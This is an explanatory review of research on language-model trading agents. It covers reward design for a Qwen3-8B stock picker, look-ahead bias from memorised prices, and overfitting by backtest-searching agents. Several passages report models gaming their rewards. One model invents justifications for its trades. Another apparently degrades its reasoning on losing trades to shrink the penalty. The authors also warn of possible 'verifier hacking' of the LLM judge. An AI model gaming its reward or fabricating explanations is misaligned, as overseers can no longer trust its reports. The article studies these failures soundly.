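The model, Qwen3-8B, is a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each trading day it received about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of news, price trends and comments from executives and analysts. It also received one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. It then reasoned in writing and picked Chinese shares. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days in excess of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies:

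$$r = \sum_i w_i\,(\rho_i - \rho_{\text{index}}) - 2c$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the ten-day return of share $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, which is proportional to the company's market value, and $c$ is a trading cost of 0.15% each way. Suppose the model picks two shares with weights of 75% and 25%, which gain 6% and 2% while the index gains 1%. The portfolio gains 5%, and the reward is 5% − 1% − 0.3% = 3.7%.

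Sun and colleagues trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward becomes a score relative to the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The training update makes the text of answers with above-average rewards more likely and the text of answers with below-average rewards less likely. If returns are the only reward, the update reinforces the reasoning that came before a lucky pick, regardless of what that reasoning was.

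Scoring answers within a group removes whatever the eight answers have in common, such as the index's return. Sun and colleagues argue that this removes the market trend, so the model learns to select shares. But differences in beta remain, so in a rising market a high-beta portfolio scores well without any skill in picking shares.

The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025, only about two dozen separate ten-day periods. Fifteen styles with eight answers each give up to 120 portfolios a day, but all of them are scored on the same price moves. More answers therefore do not average out the luck in those prices, just as repeated passes over a random walk do not.

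The test covered July to October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model should not have been able to remember the outcomes. A little information may have leaked between the training and test periods, because ten-day rewards for late June depend on prices in July. Sun and colleagues ran the test on later historical data for Chinese shares and on US shares, with news in English. No model was trained on US data.

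### Higher profits and worse reasoning

After training on returns alone, the model earned 37.62% in the Chinese test, compared with 32.60% for the untrained model. Its consistency score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the news, the reasoning and the trade agree, fell from 0.897 to 0.437. Its hallucination rate, a measure of made-up claims, rose from 0.019 to 0.225. In the US test, it earned 12.63%, less than the untrained model's 16.90%.

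Sun and colleagues think the model memorised shares that had done well during the training year, bought them again, and made up reasons for doing so. They call this overfitting to spurious momentum. But the model made the extra profit in China on four months of data it had not trained on, so what it learned was probably not just noise. If it was buying the previous year's winners, those shares seem to have kept doing well. The paper does not report how often the model picked them, and that figure would test the explanation directly.

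If the model had memorised Chinese shares, that could explain why the training did not help in the US, but not why the model did worse there than before. Perhaps it had learned to rely less on the news, or to choose a type of share that was doing well in China. The drop could also be partly due to chance, since the untrained model's US return had a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points.

### Rewarding the reasoning

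Sun and colleagues used a second language model, Doubao-seed-1.8, as a judge to score the reasoning. A search step first finds the passages about the chosen shares, which cuts the judge's input from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000. The judge then separately scores whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The consistency score $s$ is the average of these three scores.

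The researchers tried two ways of combining it with the return. One adds a fixed bonus, $r + 2s$. The other, which they prefer, scales the return:

$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0 \end{cases}$$

Better reasoning makes a gain count for more and a loss count for less. The table shows the results of both formulas, and of plain multiplication, for four hypothetical trades, with returns in per cent.

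| Trade | Return only, $r$ | Fixed bonus, $r+2s$ | Plain multiplication, $r \times s$ | Scaled, $G(r,s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky gain: $r=6$, $s=0.1$ | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Well-argued gain: $r=4$, $s=0.9$ | 4.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Badly argued loss: $r=-4$, $s=0.1$ | −4.0 | −3.8 | −0.4 | −7.6 |
| Well-argued loss: $r=-4$, $s=0.9$ | −4.0 | −2.2 | −3.6 | −4.4 |

Under the scaled reward, the well-argued trade gets 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 and the lucky one gets 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, even though the lucky trade made more money.

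The method depends on lucky trades having poor explanations, which Sun and colleagues assume when they conclude that scaling the reward improves its ratio of signal to noise. But a lucky trade can also have a good explanation. If a share gains 6%, with one percentage point due to the reason given and five due to chance, a perfect consistency score multiplies both parts by 1.5, so their ratio stays the same.

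As a side effect, the formula multiplies gains by more than losses when the consistency score is above 0.75. The model's average score in China with this reward was 0.974. At that score, an equal chance of gaining or losing 5% has an average reward of about +1.1, which gives the model an incentive to gamble. Spooner and colleagues had steadied their market maker by doing the opposite, cutting the reward for gains from inventory while counting losses in full. The effect in Trade-R1 may have been small, because its scoring within groups puts every group's rewards on the same scale, which weakens the incentive.

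### Worse reasoning on losing trades

Plain multiplication has the more obvious flaw that bad reasoning reduces the penalty for a loss. In the table, it cuts the penalty for a 4% loss from 3.6 to 0.4. When Sun and colleagues trained a model this way, its average consistency score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They conclude that the model had learned to lower its score in losing markets to reduce the penalty.

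Training could produce this behaviour without the model planning it. On a day when all eight portfolios lost money, the answer with the worst reasoning could get the best reward, and the update would make such answers more likely when the news looked similar. Over time, the model might learn to reason badly whenever the news was gloomy.

It is less clear that this happened. The model has to write its reasoning before anyone knows whether the trade will lose, and if it could reliably foresee losses, it would do better to pick other shares. Bad reasoning might also lead to bad trades, which would produce a similar gap without any evasion. The scaled-reward results are some evidence against this alternative, since that model still scored 0.966 on losing trades, but its scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a gap.

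### How well the remedy worked

The table gives average results for the four-month backtests. The figures after ± are standard deviations, over five training runs for each trained model.

| Model | China: return | China: Sharpe ratio | China: consistency | US: return | US: Sharpe ratio | US: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 2.79 | 0.897 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 2.18 | 0.774 |
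| Returns only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 3.03 | 0.437 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 1.71 | 0.659 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 3.07 | 0.956 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 1.47 | 0.758 |
| Scaled | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 3.04 | 0.974 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 1.95 | 0.777 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the scaled reward generalises better across markets. The model trained on it earned 2.7 points more in the US than the model trained on returns alone, but with five runs each, that difference has a standard error of about two points. It also earned less in the US than the untrained model (15.34% against 16.90%), although the spreads overlap so much that this difference means little either. In China, the two rewards produced almost the same profit. The scaled reward may have limited the damage that training did to US performance, but there is no sign that any of the training improved it.

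None of the Qwen models matched the index's Sharpe ratio in either market. In China, they earned about twice as much as the index with roughly twice its volatility, and their worst drawdowns were 10% to 12%, compared with 4% for the index. Someone who borrowed at the risk-free rate to hold more of the index could have earned a higher return at the same volatility. Over four months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.7, so these figures neither demonstrate nor rule out skill in picking shares.

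The improvement in reasoning is also weaker than it looks. The judge's score was part of the reward, so a high score in China mainly shows that training increased the reward. On US news, the model trained with the scaled reward scored 0.777, about the same as the untrained model's 0.774, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. It may have learned what satisfies the judge on Chinese news summaries, not how to reason better in general. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might lead the model to find ways around the check, which they call "verifier hacking". They stopped training at a preset step, before it had fully converged.

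A high consistency score also does not guarantee a good trade. Sun and colleagues tested several larger models without further training, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest return in the US test (21.3%) but the lowest consistency score (0.471). This is only one model over four months, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if consistent reasoning were the main source of profit.

In an example from the paper's appendix, the model is prompted to find distressed companies with new management and considers Webtoon, a digital comics company that had just beaten earnings forecasts. The model writes several times that the news doesn't mention new management at the companies it is considering. It still leans towards buying Webtoon because strong earnings could indicate a turnaround. A judge can confirm that the earnings figures are accurate and mark down the inference that a turnaround is under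 way. But even if the news supported every step of the reasoning, that would not show that the news predicts the next ten days' return.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark covering three market periods, reports that agents bought the shares with the best news, but that the news score had no predictive value and no run had a significant alpha. An agent like this could do well on all three of the judge's checks, because its trades did follow from what it had read.

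The quality of the check can greatly affect profit. When the judge read the full text instead of selected passages, the trained model earned 26.45% in China, less than the untrained model. Unreliable scores from a judge add more noise to a reward that is already noisy.

Checking the reasoning may still be worthwhile for other reasons. A fund that has to explain its trades to clients or regulators would not want a model that invents its evidence, even a profitable one. Accurate explanations are part of that fund's true objective, so by its standard, training on returns alone failed in China too. *Trading-R1* (2025), an earlier model trained to trade with GRPO, was rewarded for the structure of its written argument and for grounding its claims in evidence, as well as for its trading decision.

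A researcher could test whether a model's picks depend on the news by giving it another day's news and seeing whether the picks change. If the model kept choosing the same shares, its explanations could not be the real reason for its picks, however highly a judge scored them. This test would be harder to game than a judge's score, as long as nobody used its result as a training reward.

### Better predictions and lower returns

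Another way to reduce noise in the reward is to base it on correct predictions instead of profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as bullish, bearish or in consolidation, meaning no clear move either way. Its inputs were daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators. They first trained it on labeled examples, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the prediction was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise.

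The trained model classified days significantly more accurately than the original model, but it earned a lower return in simulated trading. Jang and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the reward, which did not account for risk or the size of price moves. The test used a single asset, so some of the difference in return could also be luck.

Rewarding a model for correct market labels can favour one that earns less. In a hypothetical 100-day period, 60 are consolidation days with an average return of zero, 20 are bullish days on which Bitcoin gains 3%, and 20 are bearish days on which it loses 3%. The agent buys for the day when it predicts a bullish market and otherwise holds cash. A model that always predicts consolidation is right 60% of the time and earns nothing. A second model is right only 48% of the time, correctly labelling 10 bullish days, 8 bearish days and 30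 consolidation days. It also labels 5 bearish days and 30 consolidation days as bullish, so its profit before costs is 10 × 3% − 5 × 3%, or 15 percentage points.

Even a model that only has to predict up or down can be right most of the time and lose money. If correct predictions gain an average of $g$ and wrong ones lose an average of $l$, an agent that is right with probability $p$ earns

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

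per trade, so it breaks even when $p = l/(g+l)$. An agent that is right 60% of the time, gains 1% when right and loses 2% when wrong will lose 0.2% per trade on average. Another that is right only 45% of the time, but gains 2% and loses 1%, will make 0.35%.

Other measures of prediction error can mislead in the same way. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) points out that using today's closing price as the forecast for tomorrow's often gives a very small squared error. For a \$100 share that typically moves by 1% a day, the forecast will usually be within a dollar or two. But it always predicts no change, so it never gives a reason to trade.

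Economists noticed the gap between forecast accuracy and profit long before language models. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why companies pay for professional forecasts that are barely more accurate than simple rules. They found only very weak relationships between the usual error measures and the profits from using a forecast. Directional accuracy can be a better guide. *Professional economic forecasts* (1995) describes it as highly correlated with profits in an interest-rate setting. This is easiest to explain if the moves there were fairly similar in size, so that one wrong call could not wipe out the gains from many right ones.

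### From a forecast to a bet

A forecast's profitability also depends on the price and on how much the agent bets. In a prediction market, a contract pays \$1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a contract costs 50 cents, the true probability of the event is 60%, and an agent thinks it is 90%. The agent's forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the market's by only 10, but the agent still profits on average because it pays 50 cents for a contract with an expected payout of 60 cents.

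With three or more possible outcomes, a forecast can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In another of their examples, the contracts cost 10, 89 and 1 cents, the agent's probabilities are 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The agent's forecast has a lower squared error than the market's. But if the agent bets on the outcome where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5.

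Gu and colleagues propose a betting rule that avoids this. In one version, the agent's position in each outcome is twice the difference between its own probability and the price. The expected profit is then

$$\text{profit} = (S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{market}}) + D - L$$

$S$ is an accuracy score, the negative of the expected squared error. $D$ is the squared distance between the agent's forecast and the market's prices, and $L$ is the extra cost from the agent's own price impact. For the 50-cent contract, counting both "yes" and "no", the accuracy gap is −0.16 and $D$ is 0.32, so the expected profit is 0.16 before price impact. If $D$ is at least as large as $L$, an agent that is more accurate than the market makes money on average.

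They tested the rule on 94,453 language-model forecasts, using archived prices and assuming that bets did not move them. With one prompt, GPT-5.5's forecasts were less accurate than the market's, which cost 15.4% of the money bet, but their disagreement with the market added 32.2%, for a return of 16.8%. Returns also depended on how the money was bet. With one set of Gemini 3.1 Pro forecasts, the rule returned about 30 percentage points more than putting the money on the forecasts that disagreed most with the market. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting forecast quality separately from trading returns for this reason.

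Gu and colleagues also ran a small trial with real money. An agent using Gemini 3 turned \$200 into \$360.67 in 26 days on Kalshi, a US prediction market, with a win rate of only 50.9%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. They present the trial as a check that the rule can work with real fees and limited liquidity, not as reliable evidence of skill.

### Accuracy or profit as the reward

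Jang and colleagues recommend designing rewards around risk-adjusted profit. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* similarly proposes scoring a forecast by the size of the price move as well as its direction. Either change would stop a model from earning a high reward by being right mostly on days when prices barely move. But Sun and colleagues' first model already had a reward based on the size of returns, and they blame its failure on the noise in those returns.

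Profit is a noisier measure of a trading agent's skill than accuracy. Suppose an agent predicts the direction of daily moves correctly 55% of the time, the moves are normally distributed, and its accuracy does not depend on their size. Its expected accuracy would be two standard errors above 50% after about 400 days, but its expected profit would take about 630 days to be two standard errors above zero. The difference would be greater for Bitcoin, where a few very large moves can dominate a year's returns. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can therefore learn from less data than one rewarded for profit, but profit is closer to what the designer wants.

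## Language-model agents that remember the test period

Many backtests of language-model traders use years covered by the model's training text, so the model can make money by recalling how prices moved. Sun and colleagues instead tested their model on months after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing.

Suppose a developer simulates trading in January 2023. The prompt contains only older prices and news, and asks whether to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. But the model's training text includes later articles about how Nvidia soared in 2023 on demand for AI chips. Training made such sentences more probable, and the model's parameters stay the same whatever date the prompt gives. The developer wants a decision based on $P(\text{rise} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the information in the prompt, but gets one based on

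$$P(\text{rise} \mid x,\, D)$$

where $D$ is the training text, including reports of what happened next. The first probability might be 52% and the second 90%.

A backtest has look-ahead bias if the model remembers the test period, even when the prompt contains no later data. Telling the model to ignore what it remembers does not reliably prevent this. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, told models not to use anything they might remember about later events, and still found signs that one of them did. A vague association between Nvidia and success is enough to make a model favour buying, even if it does not recall an exact price. A developer who picks the model or prompt with the highest profit on 2023 data may therefore be picking the one that best remembers 2023, which does not help in future trading.

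### Questions about past prices

The simplest test is to ask a model about past prices without giving it any data. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023, including one about Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. An answer within 1% earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point. The models averaged 85% on prices and 90% on the direction and size of longer price trends. Guessing a closing price that closely is very hard, so the price scores are strong evidence of recall. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing levels to within 1% for dates in its training window, but made far larger errors for later dates.

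For a similar test in an earlier benchmark, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang asked models how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Guesses by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. On the 2022 windows, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

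In his later study, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates of an earnings announcement, and asked whether the share would beat the S&P 500 around it. The model was right for 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of the 137 after it. The first figure is well above chance, and above the roughly 52% that always answering "yes" would have scored. The drop after the cutoff is less certain, because its standard error is almost five percentage points. Over all the announcements, the model was right 57.9% of the time with only the ticker and dates, but about 53% to 54% when it also read the news. It evidently remembered something about the outcomes, but relied on it less when it had news to consider.

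### Changing the facts in the prompt

A model that relies on memory should give the same answer when someone changes the evidence. Li, Zeng and colleagues tested this with five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. They chose 30 dates for each of ten US shares, then removed or rewrote important events, replaced the prices with averages or random walks, and altered the technical indicators. For FinMem, an agent that stores and retrieves past news, 82% of predictions stayed the same. For TradingAgents, in which several copies of the model play roles such as analyst and trader, 69% did. The researchers conclude that the agents were mainly repeating memorised patterns.

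The test shows that the agents were insensitive to their inputs, but memory is only one possible reason. An agent that ignored its prompt and answered "buy" at random 90% of the time and "sell" otherwise would give the same answer twice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, with no memory involved. Buying by default is common. In Wang's study, Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of 598 earnings announcements, whatever information it received. Repeating the test on dates after the model's training cutoff would help tell the two explanations apart, because a habit of buying would persist even though the model could not remember those dates. Li, Zeng and colleagues used only dates before GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023.

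To control what the models had read, they also trained two small models further on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of that data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Since each model took the same test before and after the extra training, a change in the market cannot explain the gain.

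### Results before and after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues had the same five agents trade Nasdaq-100 shares in simulations of two six-month periods, one before GPT-4o's cutoff and one after it. They chose the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024 because the market had returned about the same in each, 13.8% and 13.4%. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

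Benhenda made a similar comparison with five technology shares: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Holding all five returned 25.3% from April to September 2021 and 24.8% from July to December 2024. Besides ordinary models, he tested three commercial models, called Pitinf, whose training text is meant to stop in January 2020, so it should include nothing from either period. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from holding all five shares, in percentage points.

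| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

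The ordinary models did much better in the period they had read about. But the market may have changed in ways that hurt the agents, even though its overall return was similar. The last three rows support this explanation, because those rules have no memory of later prices, yet their relative returns changed by as much as 11 points in either direction. The ordinary models' relative returns fell by more than that, but each result rests on only six monthly decisions about five shares.

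The Pitinf models' results are partial evidence against the objection, because the models faced the same change in the market and their results barely changed. But an agent that held equal amounts of the five shares would also show almost no change, and Pitinf-Small's returns were nearly identical to that agent's in both periods. Pitinf-Large's results are more informative, though it would take more periods to show that its lead was not luck.

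Comparing results before and after the cutoff also misses timing errors in the data, which can inflate profits in both periods. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because many headlines came out after that day's close. It lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest matched headlines by publication time and traded at the next open.

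### Hiding names on both sides of the cutoff

A stronger design runs each decision twice, with and without the company's name, and compares the two versions before and after the cutoff. A change in the market affects both versions, so if the name helps only before the cutoff, memory is the likely reason.

Wang did this for 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. In the anonymous version, he replaced each company with an alias, masked people, products and dates, and rescaled prices to start at 100. An automatic scan of 4,830 anonymous prompts found no remaining names or dates. Trades opened the day before the market could react to the announcement and closed at the end of the day it did.

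The effect was largest for an agent that reasoned in several steps using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. On announcements from 2020 and 2022, before the model's cutoff, the agent earned 32.6 basis points per announcement with names and 1.4 without. On announcements from 2026, after the cutoff, it lost 25.5 with names and, going by the overall averages, about 8 without. The changed market may therefore explain a fall of about 9 basis points, but returns with names fell by 58.

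The advantage from company names, adjusted for exposure to the general market and to styles such as growth, was 30 basis points before the cutoff and −22 after it. The difference is nearly four times its standard error. But Wang tested four models on the full set of announcements, running each only once, and for the other three the named and anonymous versions never differed by more than 7 basis points. If names had only helped the model recall outcomes, the advantage after the cutoff should have been near zero. The negative figure could be chance, or the model may have relied on outdated associations with the companies.

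Knowing a company's name can also help an agent for legitimate reasons. In a second test, Wang took 409 cases where a share had fallen at least 3% on bad news and had agents decide whether to buy. The agents mostly picked better shares when they knew the names, but for agents that reasoned in several steps, this advantage did not shrink after the cutoff. Those agents may have used general knowledge, such as what kind of business the company was in. A developer who saw only the results from before the cutoff might have mistaken this advantage for memory.

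The agents' warnings of further falls are more consistent with memory. During the 2020 crash, Gemini's ranking of which shares would fall another 10% scored 0.73 with company names and 0.57 without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that can identify a company in March 2020 may have been trained on data showing how far its shares went on to fall. Removing names does not rule out the use of memory. Benhenda cites research in which models recognised disguised companies from context, and Wang concedes that a famous crash may be recognisable from the price moves alone.

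A model can also remember a period without profiting from it. In the earlier benchmark, agents made weekly decisions about 56 large US shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Across 43 pairs of named and anonymous runs, the named versions returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, far less than the typical 5.2-point gap between runs of the same model with different random seeds. The named versions had a higher beta in 38 of the 43 pairs, so the difference was mostly that they held more shares. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had recalled the 2022 moves well, made no better forecasts when it knew the names. A model's ability to recite old prices is a reason to distrust its backtest, but it does not prove that memory produced the profit.

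### Longer tests with failed companies included

The choice of shares and dates can also inflate backtest results. FinMem's published test covered five shares over six months. The published test of FinAgent, which adds tools such as chart reading, covered six shares, also over six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtesting system called FINSABER to re-evaluate both agents.

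The first new runs covered the dates of FinMem's original test, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem had reported a return of 61.8% on Tesla. In the new runs, the agent returned 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both results were much better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. On Amazon, however, the agent lost 20.1% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock lost 13.3%.

FINSABER then extended the test to 2004–2024. A long test on today's famous companies would suffer from survivorship bias, which can be large. The 56 companies in Wang's benchmark, all still large today, returned 40.1% in 2020 when held in equal amounts, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. FINSABER instead draws shares from the companies that were in the index at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange.

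Holding randomly selected shares returned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. On the same shares, FinAgent returned 4.5% a year with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% a year with a ratio of −0.25. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14.0% and holding them returned 9.9%, but FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Li, Kim and colleagues report that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

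FINSABER restricts the dates of the data given to the agent, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. GPT-4o's training text runs to October 2023, so it could cover almost all of the twenty-year test period. This makes FINSABER a weaker test of memorisation, but it also makes the poor results more informative, because memorised outcomes should have helped the agents. Losing access to those outcomes can't explain failures in years the training text covered. A more likely explanation is that the original tests happened to use favourable shares and dates.

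### Headlines that still predict returns

Language models may still be able to extract useful information from news, even if their results after the cutoff are poor. Wang cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who had ChatGPT score headlines and found that the scores predicted returns over the following days. Prices were slower to adjust after bad news and for small companies. Memory of the outcome cannot explain such predictions when the headlines were published after the model's cutoff.

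This is compatible with the failures of the trading agents, most of which traded shares of large companies. Many investors follow those companies, so prices react to news within minutes. News about a small company may take days to have its full effect, which gives a model that interprets it correctly time to trade. But small companies' shares also have higher trading costs and market impact.

Headline ratings may weakly predict returns even for large companies. In Wang's benchmark data, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, about 2.5 standard errors above zero. But 82% of the top-rated shares were replaced from one day to the next, and a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would have wiped out the difference in returns between the best- and worst-rated groups. Like some of the evolved trading rules, the ratings could have slight predictive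 power without being profitable.

### Attempts to remove the memory

The most direct remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period, as the Pitinf models are meant to be. A developer who wants to backtest over twenty years would need a series of such models, each with a later cutoff than the last, and the early ones would have much less text to learn from.

Li, Zeng and colleagues propose a system called FactFin, in which a language model writes trading code instead of making each trade. The system revises the code and favours versions whose decisions change when the inputs change. From July 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff, FactFin had the highest return on all six assets tested. It returned 36.7% on Apple, whose shares lost 3.4%. Memory of the outcomes cannot explain these results, but one year is a short test. Without the step that favours sensitivity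 to inputs, FactFin still returned 28.1% on Apple, so that step was not the main source of the profit.

FactFin also kept far fewer of its predictions when the researchers altered the facts, keeping only 31% on Apple. This is weaker evidence, because the system selects code that scores low on this measure. Code that reacted to every meaningless price movement would also score low.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes another way to reduce look-ahead bias in backtests that use language models. Such a correction should remove the advantage that names give before the model's training cutoff and leave results after the cutoff unchanged. A lower backtest profit alone does not show that the correction works, because anything that makes a model worse at trading also lowers its profit. Suppose a model earns 30 basis points per trade with names and 5 without them before its cutoff, and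 5 either way afterwards. A good correction would lower the 30 to about 5 and leave the other figures unchanged. If the corrected model earned 5 before the cutoff but lost 10 after it, the correction would have removed useful knowledge along with the memory of the test period.

Until a correction passes that test, the safest evidence comes from data after the cutoff, but there is rarely much of it. In Wang's earnings study, only 75 announcements came after every model's cutoff, so a model would have to be right on more than 62.7% of them for the result to be statistically significant. One of the 34 agent versions made a profit at least two standard errors above zero on those announcements, about what chance alone would produce.

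## Research agents that search for strategies by backtest

The language-model agents described so far decided on individual trades. Others propose a complete strategy, backtest it, read the score and propose another, as a researcher would. The developer keeps whatever scores best.

In *Hard to Fool* (2026), Henry Zhang compares searching for strategies by backtest with a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's agent edits the training script of a neural network, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the validation score improves. Zhang argues that this works in machine learning because a better validation score usually means a better model, but that the same loop produces false discoveries in trading research.

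### Optimising a backtest without training

The loop doesn't change the model's weights. It changes the prompt, which can include the earlier strategies and their scores. If $x_k$ is the $k$th strategy and $\hat{R}(x_k)$ is its backtest score, the model draws the next one from

$$x_{k+1} \sim P\big(x \mid x_1, \hat{R}(x_1), \ldots, x_k, \hat{R}(x_k)\big)$$

A high backtest score makes the agent more likely to propose similar strategies, much as a policy-gradient update makes profitable positions more likely. Even if scores didn't affect its proposals, keeping the highest-scoring of many strategies would still favour lucky ones.

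An agent that repeatedly modifies its best strategy can overfit faster than one that tests unrelated strategies. Suppose every proposed change is worthless, but on the recorded prices it adds or subtracts half a percentage point of annual return with equal probability. The agent keeps only the changes that raise the backtested return. After 40 proposals it has kept about 20, so the backtested annual return has risen by about 10 points, while the expected future return has not changed. The best of 40 unrelated strategies, each a random combination of 40 such changes, would show a gain of only about 7 points. A correction for testing 40 independent strategies would therefore be too small for this agent.

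### A hundred proposals from two models

In Gencay's searches, the agent picked price and volume measures from a list, combined them into a signal, and chose a type of portfolio, rather than writing code. In each round, it received a hint, such as momentum or low volatility, and proposed a complete new strategy. This makes its attempts more independent of each other than if it kept editing its best strategy.

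The data were daily prices for 453 large US companies, and strategies could trade the 200 with the highest recent trading volume. The agent searched for strategies on data from 2017–2021, and Gencay tested them on 2022–2025. He charged a 0.01% commission, a 0.02% spread, market impact that grew with the square root of order size, and 0.5% a year for borrowing shares to sell short. He used a current list of companies, so survivorship bias should have inflated the strategies' results.

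The table shows the best strategy from each search. Returns are totals over the four test years. For the two passive portfolios, the deflated Sharpe ratio counts only one try.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 100 proposals | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7% | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 100 proposals | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% | 0.18 |
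| GPT-4.1, five shorter searches | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 26% to 33% | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Equal amounts of all shares | 1.15 | 0.60 | 40.8% | 0.99 |
| SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% | 0.98 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy bet against recent price moves, using a momentum indicator and unusual trading volume. It beat both passive portfolios in the search period. But the search had recorded 102 tries, and the best of 102 worthless strategies would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.21 by chance. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of tries, was 0.86, below the usual minimum of 0.95. The estimated probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, because most other candidates lost money.

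Gencay rejected every strategy that the models found, but this is not strong evidence that all of them were worthless. The five shorter searches produced strategies that made money in the test, with Sharpe ratios close to SPY's. These may not be five separate successes, because three of the runs chose nearly identical strategies. Gencay points out that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data before its measured ratio is two standard errors above zero. By the same calculation, SPY's ratio over the four test years was only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so this test could not have confirmed a moderately good strategy.

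He therefore ran a longer test on 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The agent searched for strategies in data from 2007–2016, and he tested them on 2017–2025. SPY and an equal mix of the funds had Sharpe ratios clearly above zero. The agent's best strategy lost 21% over the nine-year test, while a portfolio with random weights gained 23%. The estimated probability of overfitting had been 80%, so this time the warning was accurate.

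Gencay is an independent researcher assessing a system he built. He also tested his own gold-trading rules, which had gained 34% in 2007–2016. They lost 13% in 2017–2025, while holding gold gained 257%.

### Why counting tries misses leaked data

Gencay planted a strategy that had access to the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the test period, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the overfitting test. The agent could not select it because the list of measures it chose from excluded any that used future data.

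A leak adds a third term to the backtest score, alongside a policy's true value and the error that comes from having only one price history:

$$\hat{R}(x) = V(x) + \varepsilon(x) + \lambda(x)$$

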